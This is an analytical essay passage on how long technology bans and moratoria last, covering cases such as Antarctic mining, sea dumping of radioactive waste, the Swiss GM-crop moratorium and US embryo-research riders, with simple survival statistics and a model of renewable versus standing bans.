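The ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea is a good test of this view, because several of the governments it binds never accepted the reasons for it. Countries had routinely dumped such waste since the 1940s. The London Convention of 1972 prohibited dumping only the most dangerous material, such as spent reactor fuel. Low-level waste is less radioactive, but there is much more of it, so disposing of it on land is expensive. Most scientists thought that dumping it at sea did little harm.

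Greenpeace began a campaign against all radioactive dumping in 1978 and won support from Spain, the Nordic countries and several Pacific island states, none of which dumped waste themselves. The voluntary moratorium followed in 1983. Britain planned to ignore it but had to stop dumping when its seafarers' union refused to handle the waste. Japan wanted to resume dumping in the Pacific.

When the parties extended the moratorium in 1985, they set no end date, so its supporters no longer had to win a vote to keep it. Over the next eight years, Japan and the United States came to support a permanent ban. Britain and France lobbied against one but abstained at the decisive meeting in 1993, along with Russia, China and Belgium. No country voted against the ban. Russia at first said it would keep dumping, but changed its plans after Japan promised to help pay for a treatment plant, and formally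 accepted the ban in 2005.

Britain, France and Japan obeyed the ban even though they still argued that it was a needless concession to public fear and that the sea was the best place for low-level waste. They seem to have been following a norm, since they were avoiding a reputation as polluters more than a danger. But they had also found other ways to get rid of the waste, so they had less to gain from dumping it at sea. The United States had already stopped in 1970 because it decided that the sea was not the cheapest option. The record doesn't show how much of the obedience came from the norm and how much from the cheaper alternatives.

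The case fits the inertia view less well than it might seem to, because people were actively defending the moratorium before it became a ban. Greenpeace and its allies kept up the pressure for 15 years, and a union enforced the moratorium when a government would not. Freitas-Groff's finding that policies don't build their own support may hold for an ordinary state law but not for a ban backed by an international campaign.

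### Mining in Antarctica

The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 left minerals out of it because they thought the subject was too controversial and could wait. Commercial interest in the minerals grew in the 1970s. In 1976 the parties agreed to negotiate rules for mining, and to hold off exploring for minerals or extracting them until they had agreed on the rules. This was a bargaining moratorium, and the parties expected mining to follow.

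In 1988, after ten years of talks, the parties to the Antarctic Treaty unanimously adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict environmental conditions. By then a coalition of environmental groups wanted to make the whole continent a "world park". In 1989 Australia and France announced that they would not ratify the convention. Herzog and Parson explain that this prevented it from taking effect, because every original party to the treaty had to ratify it.

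Instead, the parties adopted the Madrid Protocol in 1991, which prohibits any activity relating to minerals except scientific research. Herzog and Parson call this a fifty-year moratorium, and many journalists have written that it expires in 2048. According to Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, that is a misconception, and the ban has no time limit. The date matters only because the procedure for changing the ban gets somewhat easier then, fifty years after the protocol took effect. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty sets out the conditions:

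1. Until 2048, all the Consultative Parties, the countries with decision-making rights under the treaty, must agree to any change.
2. From 2048, any one of them can call a review conference. A change then needs a majority of all parties, including three-quarters of the countries that were Consultative Parties in 1991.
3. The change takes effect only when all 26 of those countries have agreed to it.
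4. The parties cannot remove the ban on mining unless a binding set of rules for mining is already in force.

Each of the 26 countries will therefore still have a veto after 2048. If each were 95 percent likely to agree to mining, independently of the others, the chance that all would agree would be 0.95 to the power of 26, or about 26 percent. Governments influence each other, so the real chance could be higher, but a veto could easily block even a large majority in favor of mining.

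The United States insisted on a way out of the ban. As Herzog and Parson describe it, if an amendment to open the continent to mining has not taken effect within three years, any party can withdraw from the protocol and begin mining two years later. A single country therefore can't hold all the others to the ban forever. Herzog and Parson suggest that a stricter ban might not survive the discovery of a very valuable deposit, so the exit may help to keep the agreement together, though it could also be seen as a serious weakness.

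Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* also notes that the protocol allows countries to negotiate a mining agreement to replace the ban. So far they have shown no sign of wanting one. In 2016 all 29 countries with decision-making rights declared a "firm commitment to retain" the ban, according to Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctica* (2016). They did so partly to correct press reports that it would expire. They were still dealing with the same mistake at their 2023 meeting in Helsinki. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Final Report of the Forty-fifth Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2023) has an appendix of changes to the text about the ban on the treaty's own website. These corrections make sense because if enough governments and companies believed that the ban ended in 2048, they might start preparing for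 its end.

These declarations cost the countries very little, because nobody has found a deposit in Antarctica that is worth the expense of mining. The ban also stops companies from prospecting, so they are unlikely to find anything that would make them lobby for repeal. The Antarctic ban has lasted well, but no discovery has yet given countries a strong financial reason to end it.

### Technologies that people left alone

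The evidence for this view goes beyond formal bans. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of new technology, lists many technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust" without a nuclear explosion. In England, inventors stayed away from mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

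The sawmills are almost a pure case of inertia, since there was never a ban, but belief in one outlasted any concern behind it. Most of the other cases are less clear. Maas acknowledges that governments dropped some of these technologies because they looked too expensive or unlikely to work, and others because of infighting. Real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have been the reason in only a few cases.

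Maas also argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. People remember the weapons that countries built and the treaties that failed, but weapons dropped at the design stage get little attention, and later readers assume they could never have worked. This is a fair point about memory, but a list of successes is also biased. Without a count of failed attempts at restraint, the list can show that long restraint is possible but not how likely it is.

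AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines the causes in more detail, using Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate). By its estimate, geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much.

Part of the explanation is that a regulator who approves a reactor that later melts down will be blamed, while one who rejects a safe reactor loses nothing, because nobody can point to the harm. Regulators therefore have little reason to relax a rule even when the danger has shrunk. Opponents of nuclear power and of deliberately infecting research volunteers also still cite accidents and scandals from decades ago, which keeps the old dangers vivid in people's minds.

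Restraint can also prevent the progress that would have made people reconsider. New technologies usually get cheaper by a roughly constant fraction each time the total amount built doubles. If that fraction is r, the cost after n doublings is:

C(n) = C(0) × (1 − r)^n

If r is 20 percent, five doublings cut the cost by about two-thirds. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper in this way until around 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to slow construction. With few new plants, the industry learned less about how to build them cheaply and safely, and high costs then became a reason not to build more. Research on reflecting sunlight has a similar problem. Opponents object to experiments because nobody has shown that they are safe, which would itself require experiments.

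But norms can change quickly when only a small group upholds them. Climate scientists had long avoided the subject of geoengineering. AI Impacts reports that after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years. Even after scientists began writing more about it, campaigners still stopped outdoor experiments.

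### The fear that a temporary halt would become permanent

If bans last this easily, someone who wants only a pause has reason to worry about supporting one. When Freitas-Groff published his summary, John Halstead, who has evaluated policy campaigns, pointed out that bad policies would persist just as long as good ones.

The worry is most prominent in the debate about AI. Maas notes that most thinkers who fear extinction from AI still believe people should eventually build advanced systems, because safe ones could advance science, increase wealth and reduce other dangers. For them, a halt that nobody could lift would be a great loss. The essayist Scott Alexander estimated a more than 50 percent chance that, without AI, people would be dead or in steep decline within a century. Others feared that a lasting ban would require a world government or a police state.

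Heninger replied that a long pause in one field is fairly ordinary. Regulation held back the American nuclear industry, which started building almost no new plants in the 45 years after 1978, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who learned in 1978 that construction would nearly stop might have expected a war or an economic collapse. Heninger also noted that most of the historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. For a ban to last a thousand years, each generation would have to persuade the next that it was worth keeping, which a police state that nobody believed in would do badly.

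This is a better reply to the fear of dystopia than to the fear of losing the technology. The nuclear bans are more reassuring about the second fear. Illinois and Sweden both adopted bans or phase-outs that looked permanent, and both reversed them once enough politicians wanted the electricity. Even in Freitas-Groff's data, about a fifth of the policies that barely passed were no longer in force a century later. Still, the Illinois ban on large reactors lasted almost 39 years, which was effectively permanent for someone who was middle-aged in 1987 and hoped to benefit from what it prohibited.

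## How long bans last in the records we have

Illinois kept its ban on new reactors for almost 39 years, while New Orleans repealed its ban on facial recognition in less than two. Neither case shows how long a typical ban lasts. To find that out, someone would have to list bans regardless of outcome and follow them all to the same date, which nobody seems to have done for technology bans. Two rougher lists exist, and the longer one has led people to think that bans are getting shorter.

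### Kelly's thousand years of prohibitions

For *The Futility of Prohibition*, an essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past 1,000 years. He found about 40, counting only official bans on a specific technology by a nation, a religious group or a whole culture. A few lasted a century or more. By his dates, Japan outlawed guns for 100 years under the shoguns, Italy outlawed silk reeling for 200, and Ming China outlawed exploration ships for 300.

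Kelly plotted the length of each ban against the year it began, and the later bans were shorter. He thinks this is because technology now changes faster. An invention that once stayed in use for centuries may now go out of fashion in a few years, and a ban on it lasts about as long. He concludes that prohibitions "are in effect postponements". He accepts that a delay can be useful, as the Amish find, but thinks a ban can't get rid of a technology that people consider immoral.

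Kelly also argues, independently of the chart, that a technology banned in one place thrives elsewhere and eventually returns, as guns did in Japan. But his evidence that bans have become shorter comes from the chart, which includes only bans that had already ended.

### Why ended bans look short

The recent bans that will last longest are missing from Kelly's chart because they are still in force. A ban that began 20 years ago can be on the chart only if it lasted 20 years or less, whereas one that began in 1600 could have lasted four centuries. Statisticians call the durations of bans still in force censored, meaning that we know only how long they have lasted so far.

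Suppose bans have always lasted 50 years on average, with the same chance of ending every year, about 2 percent. Among bans that began T years ago and have since ended, the average length is:

A(T) = m − T / (exp(T/m) − 1)

Here m is the true average, 50 years. The formula comes from splitting the bans into those that have ended and those still in force. After T years, the share still in force is s = exp(−T/m). Since the yearly chance of ending never changes, these survivors will last another m years on average, or T + m in total. The two groups together must average m:

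m = (1 − s) × A(T) + s × (T + m)

Solving this for A(T) gives the formula. The amount subtracted from m is the error that comes from leaving out the survivors, and it is largest for recent bans:

| When the bans began | Share that have ended | Average length of those that ended |
|---|---|---|
| 500 years ago | Nearly all | 50 years |
| 200 years ago | 98% | 46 years |
| 100 years ago | 86% | 34 years |
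| 50 years ago | 63% | 21 years |
| 20 years ago | 33% | 9 years |

Anyone who plotted these averages would conclude that bans had become much shorter, even though nothing about them had changed.

Bans may still have become shorter. If they had always averaged 50 years, fewer than one in 40 would be expected to last 200 years, yet Kelly found at least two that did. One possibility is that the average was always longer, which would also make the false decline steeper. With a true average of 200 years, ended bans from 500 years ago would average 155 years and those from a century ago only 46. Another possibility is that faster change has shortened bans, as Kelly argues. His chart would look much the same either way, so it is poor evidence for his explanation. Including the bans still in force, with their lengths so far, would have made it possible to tell which explanation is right.

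### Twelve moratoria

Herzog and Parson's list is shorter, but it includes moratoria that were still in force. Most of the statuses below date from April 2016, when they finished their paper, and a few are more recent.

| Moratorium | Start | Latest recorded status | Type of ending | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | 1958; again from 1991 | First ended 1961; second mostly observed in 2016 | Abandoned; none | Stalled talks and Cold War tension; later a norm against testing |
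| New territorial claims in Antarctica | 1959 | In force in 2016 | None | Suits countries with and without claims |
| Gene splicing | 1974 | Ended 1975 | Replaced by rules | New containment methods |
| US funding of fetal and embryo research | 1974; 1980; 1996 | Ended 1975; ended 1993; in force but narrowed in 2016 | Replaced by rules; repealed; none | Commission's advice; new president; yearly renewal |
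| Mining in Antarctica | 1976 | In force in 2023 | Hardened in 1991 | Environmental campaign |
| Dumping radioactive waste at sea | 1983 | In force in 2016 | Hardened in 1993 | Political pressure |
| Commercial whaling | 1986 | In force with exceptions in 2016 | None | Opponents of whaling block repeal |
| Certain complaints about intellectual property | 1995 | Ended March 2026 | Lapsed | No consensus to renew |
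| Human cloning | 1997 | Partly in force in 2016 | No single ending | Deadlock in Congress; state and foreign laws |
| EU approvals of genetically modified crops | 1999 | Ended 2004 | Replaced by rules | New ways around a deadlock |
| Drilling near the US–Mexico sea boundary | 2000 | Ended 2014 | Ended as planned | Agreement on shared oil |
| Research making viruses more dangerous | 2012; 2014 | Ended 2013; ended 2017 | Ended by researchers; replaced by rules | New guidelines; new review process |

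Five of the twelve moratoria have ended: those on gene splicing, modified crops, the sea boundary, intellectual property and virus research, though the US government suspended much of the virus research again in 2025. Another six had become stricter or were still in force at the last date recorded. Human cloning is hard to classify because scientific societies adopted five-year moratoria, Congress passed no ban, and some states and countries enacted their own.

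Fading concern plausibly caused at most one of the endings, the lapse of the moratorium on intellectual-property complaints. In virus research, concern was growing when the first halt ended. The halt on modified crops ended because of a change in voting procedure, while opponents were still fighting approvals. Herzog and Parson suggest that the crop moratorium may have eased the dispute by exhausting both sides, but people can be exhausted by a dispute and still be concerned about the issue.

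The moratorium that had lasted longest by 2016 was the freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica, which had little to do with public concern. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent in the 1940s, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. Chile suggested freezing all the claims for five to ten years, but the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze them for as long as the treaty lasts. No government had to give up its existing claims, but countries can't make new ones or strengthen old ones by building bases.

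The twelve cases also show how much difference censoring makes. Several include more than one halt, and counting each separately gives 16. Seven had ended by April 2016, after about five years on average. The other nine were still running and had already lasted 27 years on average. (This treats the bans that hardened as continuing, and counts cloning as still in force.) If the yearly chance of ending were constant, the right estimate would be:

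average length = total years in force / number of endings = 285 / 7 ≈ 41 years

Counting only the halts that ended would therefore have made the estimate about eight times too short. Leaving out cloning, the most doubtful case, lowers the estimate only to 38 years.

However, bans seem more likely to end in their early years. Five of the seven endings came within the first five years, when about 8 percent of bans ended each year, compared with about 1 percent a year after that. Bans may become more secure with age as people adjust to them. Or weak bans may simply fail early and leave only the strong ones, in which case no single ban becomes more secure. Seven endings are far too few to distinguish between these explanations.

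Four of the five early endings came when new rules or guidelines replaced the ban, and the fifth was the return to nuclear testing in 1961, at a tense point in the Cold War. Bans would also tend to end early if they depended on public alarm that faded quickly, but these cases don't seem to fit that explanation.

### The moratorium that ministers had to keep renewing

Inattention may have mattered in only one case, a rule of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Some trade treaties let a country bring a "non-violation complaint", which claims that another country's policy has deprived it of a benefit it reasonably expected, even if the policy breaks no rule. When governments negotiated TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, many did not want such complaints to apply to it. Developing countries feared complaints about their controls on drug prices, and the European Union feared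 that the United States would use complaints to demand access to European markets. The United States and Switzerland wanted to allow them, to stop countries from interpreting the agreement too narrowly.

The negotiators compromised on a five-year moratorium from 1995. Only a consensus of WTO members could extend it, so any one member could block an extension. The five years ended on January 1, 2000, and ministers did not adopt the first extension until November 2001, so the moratorium seems to have lapsed for almost two years. Members then renewed it at least eight more times, most recently in March 2024. Gervais (2026), in *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*, calls it the most reliably renewed instrument in the WTO system.

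The moratorium on complaints lapsed on March 30, 2026, at the end of a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. Ministers had a draft extension but did not adopt it. Most commentary was about a different moratorium, on customs duties for digital transmissions such as downloads. Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, writes that the complaints moratorium never got the high-level attention that might have saved it.

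This is some support for the view that bans lapse through inattention, but the moratorium on digital duties got plenty of attention and lapsed at the same conference. It had been in force since 1998, and the United States wanted to make it permanent, but Brazil and Turkey blocked that. Supporters of the moratorium on complaints had not forgotten it either. Colombia had submitted a draft extension in February, the poorest countries had also asked for one, and the chair of the responsible council had called a meeting to seek agreement. According to South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium the Status of Non Violation and Situation Complaints* (2026), a brief from an organization of developing countries, an overwhelming majority of members still wanted to extend the moratorium or rule out such complaints permanently.

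The public had never been alarmed about these complaints, so the need for repeated consensus is a better explanation than fading alarm. If each renewal had a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of ten in a row would be only about 60 percent. A ban under such a rule has a good chance of failing eventually, even if support for it never falls.

Members can revive the moratorium. Their General Council extended it between conferences in December 2019, and WTO's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints* (2026) reports that some members were calling for its return by late April. They had apparently not restored it when the General Council met on October 5 and 6, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the meeting produced no concrete decisions.

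People also disagree about whether the prohibition has ended. South Centre argues that countries still can't use these complaints because members never agreed on the rules for them, and that only a political promise not to file them has lapsed. The United States and Switzerland have long held that the complaints would become available automatically once the moratorium expired. Gervais thinks countries can now file them but would find it very hard to win, and expects them to be more useful as a threat in trade talks. IELP Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) also doubts that there will be a large number of cases. So although the date of the lapse is certain, it may change little about what countries do.

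### What the lists leave out

Herzog and Parson included only moratoria that had been adopted since about the mid-twentieth century, had caused significant debate in the United States or internationally, and had been written about enough by scholars. These criteria are sensible for comparing how moratoria work but less suitable for estimating how long bans last, because they exclude cases like a little-debated ban that a town let expire after a year. All five of their science cases come from biology and medicine, which they attribute to the greater controversy in those fields.

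Kelly's list, too, probably overrepresents famous bans. A medieval ban that a ruler dropped after two years was less likely to be recorded than one that lasted two centuries, so the early bans on his chart may look long partly because short ones are missing.

His total of 40 also looks low. If he counted countries separately, the nuclear bans and phase-outs in Germany, Belgium, Sweden, Switzerland and Denmark would alone make up an eighth of it. Even the famous cases have uncertain dates. Kelly says Japan's ban on guns lasted a century, while Maas, writing for Verfassungsblog, says it lasted 250 years. They may be using different definitions of when the ban began or stopped having any effect.

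Counting only the bans in force today would overstate how long bans last, the opposite of Kelly's error. Suppose governments adopt ten one-year bans and one fifty-year ban every decade. At any given time, about one short ban and five long ones will be in force, so five in six current bans will be long even though governments adopted ten short ones for every long one.

Neither list includes bans that failed to pass. Herzog and Parson found eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering but left them out because they studied only moratoria that had taken effect. Without the failed proposals, we can't tell whether bans last because they were adopted or because the support behind them was strong. Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums avoided this problem, but nobody seems to have done the same for technology bans.

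Some bans also last because they forbid something few people want to do, such as mining in Antarctica. Kelly makes the related point that many unwanted technologies fade away without a ban. A ban on an unwanted technology could last for centuries without showing how well bans hold up when people want to break them.

People have also held back from some technologies when there was no ban that a researcher could date. Maas mentions the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody built it, but there is no obvious date from which to measure the restraint.

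### A data set that could settle the question

A better study would start with a set of countries, states and cities rather than with famous cases. Researchers would look for every technology ban adopted in those places since, say, 1950, and every serious proposal that failed. They would follow each ban to the same final date and record whether and how it had ended, whether it had to be renewed, and whose agreement was needed to keep or lift it.

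The usual way to include unfinished cases is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It works out the share of bans that survive past any age t by going through the endings in order:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every age up to t at which a ban ended

Here n is the number of bans known to be in force just before that age, and d is the number that ended at that age. A ban that is still running counts in n only for as long as researchers have followed it.

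Of the 16 halts in Herzog and Parson's cases, as they stood in April 2016, three ended after about a year, leaving 13/16, or 81 percent, still in force. The American pause on virus research was less than two years old, so it drops out of the calculation next. One of the remaining 12 halts ended after three years, which lowers the estimated share to 74 percent. Further endings at about 5, 13 and 14 years reduce it to 54 percent, and none of the rest had ended by April 2016. On this estimate, slightly more than half of such halts last longer than 14 years. The selection problems still apply, because the calculation can't account for bans that nobody recorded.

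To find out why bans end, researchers would also need yearly measures of what was happening around each ban. News coverage and polls could measure attention, and prices could measure part of the cost of keeping the ban. A simple model of the yearly rate of ending would be:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(a × attention + c × cost + r × risk assessment)

Here h₀(t) is the ordinary rate at which bans of age t end, and we estimate a, c and r from the data. If a were −0.69, each one-point rise in attention would halve the rate, since exp(−0.69) is about 0.5. That would favor the view that bans need public attention to survive. A positive a would mean that bans last longer when they get less attention. A positive c would support the cost view. A positive r, the coefficient on assessments that found the danger manageable, would support the view that bans end when people have dealt with the risk.

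Researchers would have to estimate *a* separately for renewable and standing bans, because neglect could end a renewable ban but protect a standing one. They would also need to use attention from at least a year before the ban ended, since an attempt to repeal a ban itself attracts news coverage. Lapse, repeal and replacement by rules should each have their own rate, because a single rate would mix failures with successes. Narrowing is harder to measure, since someone would have to score how much each ban still prohibited every year.

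By a common rule of thumb, such a model needs at least ten endings for each factor, so testing five factors would take about 50 endings. Seven of the 16 halts in Herzog and Parson's cases ended. At that rate, reaching 50 endings would mean following roughly 115 bans for similar lengths of time. The two dozen or so American bans on facial recognition adopted by 2022 would be a useful start, but they are all recent and concern a single technology.

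## Whether fading attention weakens a ban or protects it

How fading attention affects a ban depends mostly on what happens to the ban if nobody acts. A ban that must be renewed ends by default, while a standing ban stays in force. People can agree that the public loses interest and still disagree about whether bans then lapse or outlast the concern behind them.

### One public and two kinds of ban

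A small model with made-up numbers shows how much the default can matter. Suppose support for a ban starts at 10, on some scale of political effort, and halves every two years, while opposition stays at 3. Legislators are busy and votes take work to arrange, so whoever wants something done has to outweigh the other side by at least 4. Support after t years is:

S(t) = 10 × 2^(−t/2)

A ban that comes up for renewal every year survives year t only if:

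S(t) − 3 ≥ 4

Opponents can repeal a standing ban only if:

3 − S(t) ≥ 4

After one year, support is 7.07, which is 4.07 more than the opposition, so the renewable ban just survives. After two years, support is 5 and the lead is only 2, so it lapses. The standing ban stays in place throughout, because even if support dropped to zero, its opponents would lead by only 3, too little to repeal it.

Now let opposition grow by 10 percent a year, as it might if the banned activity kept getting more valuable:

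| Year | Support | Opposition | Supporters' lead | Renewable ban | Standing ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.07 | 3.30 | 3.77 | Lapses | In force |
| 2 | 5.00 | 3.63 | 1.37 | Gone | In force |
| 3 | 3.54 | 3.99 | −0.46 | Gone | In force |
| 4 | 2.50 | 4.39 | −1.89 | Gone | In force |
| 5 | 1.77 | 4.83 | −3.06 | Gone | In force |
| 6 | 1.25 | 5.31 | −4.06 | Gone | Repealed |

The renewable ban lapses in year 1, when its supporters are still more than twice as strong as its opponents. The standing ban lasts until year 6, three years after its opponents overtake its supporters. The whole difference comes from the effort it takes to act. If any lead were enough to win, both bans would end in year 3.

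A renewable ban gains little if its opponents forget about it too. If opposition started at 3 and faded as fast as support, the supporters' lead would shrink from 7 to 4.95 after one year and 3.5 after two, so the ban would still lapse in year 2, without anyone having campaigned against it.

In the model, support only falls, but an approaching deadline can bring people back to an issue. Support may also stop falling, because organized groups keep working after the public has moved on. If it never dropped below 7, a renewable ban in the first version of the model would last forever. Renewal and repeal also take the same effort in the model, whereas legislators can sometimes renew a ban by copying last year's wording into a bill that has to pass anyway. Finally, a ban in the model is either fully in force or gone, whereas a real ban can be narrowed.

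These omissions matter because some renewable bans have lasted for decades.

### Genetically modified crops in Switzerland

On November 27, 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on commercially farming genetically modified crops and animals. It won 55.7 percent of the vote and a majority in all 26 cantons, Swissinfo reported, although the government and parliament had advised voters to reject it. The ban doesn't apply to field trials or to the sale of modified food and animal feed, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the SECB, the country's biosafety advisers.

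Parliament has since extended the ban five times:

| Decision | New end date | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum, 2005 | November 2010 | Time to study the risks; farming without genetic engineering |
| First extension, 2010 | November 2013 | Waiting for a national research program |
| Second extension, 2012 | 2017 | Part of the debate on farm policy for 2014–2017 |
| Third extension, proposed in 2016 | End of 2021 | Rules for keeping modified and ordinary crops apart; public skepticism |
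| Fourth extension, 2022 | End of 2025 | Legal questions about gene editing; waiting to see what the EU did |
| Fifth extension, June 2025 | December 31, 2030 | Time to pass a law on gene editing |

If the ban lasts until its present end date, a five-year measure will have run for just over 25 years.

The referendum put the original ban into the constitution, but the extensions have been ordinary laws. Parliament could therefore renew the ban without asking the voters again, which made renewal much easier than adoption had been.

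The Swiss government said it wanted to use the first extension of the ban to develop the scientific basis for a decision (Swiss Federal Council, *GMO-free agriculture*, 2009). The research program reported in 2012 that genetically modified plants were in principle no riskier than conventionally bred ones, but parliament extended the ban anyway. In *Das Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* (2026), the legal scholars Isliker, Fischer and Hettich trace how the official reasons then changed. The government pointed to public skepticism and to the value of a "no genetic engineering" label for Swiss farm products. Later it said it needed to consider gene editing, a newer set of techniques for making precise changes to DNA. The three scholars doubt that the ban is still proportionate.

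This doesn't fit the view that bans end once someone has assessed the risk very well. It doesn't fit the model well either, because support in parliament doesn't seem to have faded. In 2021 the lower house voted for the fourth extension by 144 to 27, with 19 abstentions, and rejected proposals to exempt gene editing, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*. It voted for the fifth by 153 to 42, according to Keystone-SDA's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. In the upper house nobody voted against the fifth extension and two members abstained. Parliament had opposed the ban in 2005, but these margins were larger than the one by which voters approved it.

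One reason is that hardly anyone in Switzerland seems to have felt an economic cost from the ban. *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024), by the lower house's science committee (Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates), found no visible effect on the economy. *20 Jahre Gentechmoratorium* (2025), by the campaign group SAG, credits the ban with giving Swiss agriculture a profitable reputation for food without genetic engineering, which several food labels now guarantee.

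The committee could only consider visible drawbacks, though. Isliker and colleagues report that preparing an application for a field trial takes about half a year, and getting a decision takes another half a year. Applied research in Switzerland has become less attractive because there is no prospect of selling the crop afterwards. The United States and Canada have also complained that the ban is protectionist and, in their view, breaks trade rules.

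The fifth extension looks fairly routine. When parliament passed the fourth, it ordered the government to draft new rules for gene-edited plants by the middle of 2024. The government missed the deadline, so the committee proposed two more years. It skipped the usual public consultation because the ban would stay the same and everyone's position was already known. The government asked for five years instead and got them, although the business federation economiesuisse objected that the government was dragging out the reform.

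But the deadline also gave both sides a reason to organize, whereas in the model a deadline only tests how much support is left. In September 2024, more than a year before the ban was due to expire, campaigners began collecting signatures for a new referendum on strict rules for genetic engineering. The signature sheet in SP Schweiz's *Für gentechnikfreie Lebensmittel* (2025) warned voters about the expiry date and said that biotechnology companies were lobbying to weaken the law. The committee started work on its extension two days after the campaign's official launch.

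The ban may now be more likely to be narrowed than to lapse. A government draft in BAFU's *Bundesgesetz über Pflanzen aus neuen Züchtungstechnologien* (2025) would exempt gene-edited plants without foreign genes from the moratorium. SAG warned that such a law could undermine the ban before 2030. The EU adopted looser rules for many gene-edited plants in June 2026. In ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026), the plant breeder Bruno Studer complained that Switzerland had missed the same opportunity. If parliament adopts the exemption, the moratorium could last until its 2030 end date but cover much less than it does now.

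### Fetal and embryo research in the United States

The United States has restricted public funding for fetal and embryo research through several legal forms since 1974, and inaction has had a different effect under each.

The moratorium of 1974 followed news of Scandinavian experiments on tissue from aborted fetuses and of fetal research that NIH was funding. Cook-Deegan recounts that Eunice Kennedy Shriver helped organize street demonstrations in Washington while her brother, Senator Edward Kennedy, was promoting the bill that set up a national commission on research ethics. The commission, whose advice would end the moratorium, had only four months to report on fetal research, and it did its work while the public still cared about the issue.

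The rules that replaced the moratorium relied on an ethics board, and they led to the de facto ban of 1980, when the board lost its budget to a new presidential commission. This is the clearest case of inaction creating a ban, though inattention wasn't the only cause. Before it closed, the board had found some research on in vitro fertilization acceptable and recommended changing the rules, but the health secretary never accepted the recommendation. Near the end of the Reagan administration, another secretary, Otis Bowen, decided to set up a new board but left office when he was about to sign its charter.

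Private clinics kept doing the research and paid for it with patients' fees and donations. A congressional research office concluded in 1988 that the government had lost its most direct way to influence the field by refusing to fund the research.

In 1985 Congress added a moratorium of its own on fetal research, pending a review by a new congressional ethics committee. The committee operated for eight months and never got to the review, and Congress ended its funding in 1989. The moratorium stayed in force until Congress repealed it in 1993. Drafters can thus make a temporary ban indefinite by accident if its end depends on a report and the body responsible for the report shuts down before writing it.

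Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and wanted the limits back. The bill to authorize NIH was too controversial to pass, partly because of fetal research, so they added the limits to the budget as a rider. The rider, known as the Dickey-Wicker amendment, bars NIH from funding the creation of embryos for research, or research that destroys embryos or knowingly exposes them to more than a limited risk.

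The first renewal of the rider was contested. Supporters brought up Nazi atrocities, and opponents brought up the Flat Earth Society. The wording went in and out of the bills for fiscal 1997, and in July 1996 the rider survived an attempt to remove it. In 1997, Cook-Deegan could not tell whether the 1998 budget would include it.

Congress kept renewing the rider every year, although two presidents narrowed its effect. House and Senate bills for fiscal 2026 both kept it, according to *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), a list from ERLC, the policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention. Congress has since enacted that year's health budget, as NIH's *FY 2026 Appropriations* records, and wording in both chambers' bills normally stays in the final law. A similar device has spread to the Food and Drug Administration's budget. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* describes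 a clause in the fiscal 2027 bill that would stop the agency from accepting applications for some research involving modified human embryos.

### When renewal becomes routine

A yearly rider tends to stay in place because Congress has to pass some kind of budget to keep the government open, and drafters usually start from last year's text. Legally, a rider is about the weakest kind of ban, since it expires every twelve months unless Congress acts, but someone who wants an old one gone still has to get it taken out.

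In the model, that shifts the effort required from supporters to opponents. If supporters only had to match their opponents to renew the ban, the renewable ban in the first version would last until year 4 instead of year 2. If opponents needed a lead of 4 to strike it out, it would never end, like the standing ban.

The fiscal 2026 budget gives some support to this idea. Democrats got dozens of new riders removed from the package that included the health budget, by their own account in Office of Bobby Scott's *Democrats Eliminate Dozens of Poison Pill Rider*. An old rider could evidently avoid the fight that a new one faced. But the embryo rider may have survived for reasons other than habit. Its supporters still check every year that it is there, as the Southern Baptists' list shows, and they might well win an open vote.

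Congress renewed the offshore drilling rider 26 times, then let it lapse when oil prices soared in 2008. Even after all those renewals, the ban would still expire if Congress didn't renew it again. It seems that a routinely renewed ban is about as safe as a standing one while nobody powerful objects to it, but becomes fragile again once somebody powerful does.

That is still much sturdier than we would expect from the model. Assuming the final 2026 law kept the embryo rider, it has been renewed 30 times. The offshore drilling ban was renewed 26 times and the Swiss crop ban five times, so the three together have 61 successful renewals and one failure. These bans are well known partly because they lasted, so an ordinary renewable ban must do worse. Even so, a ban can be renewed many times without much public interest.

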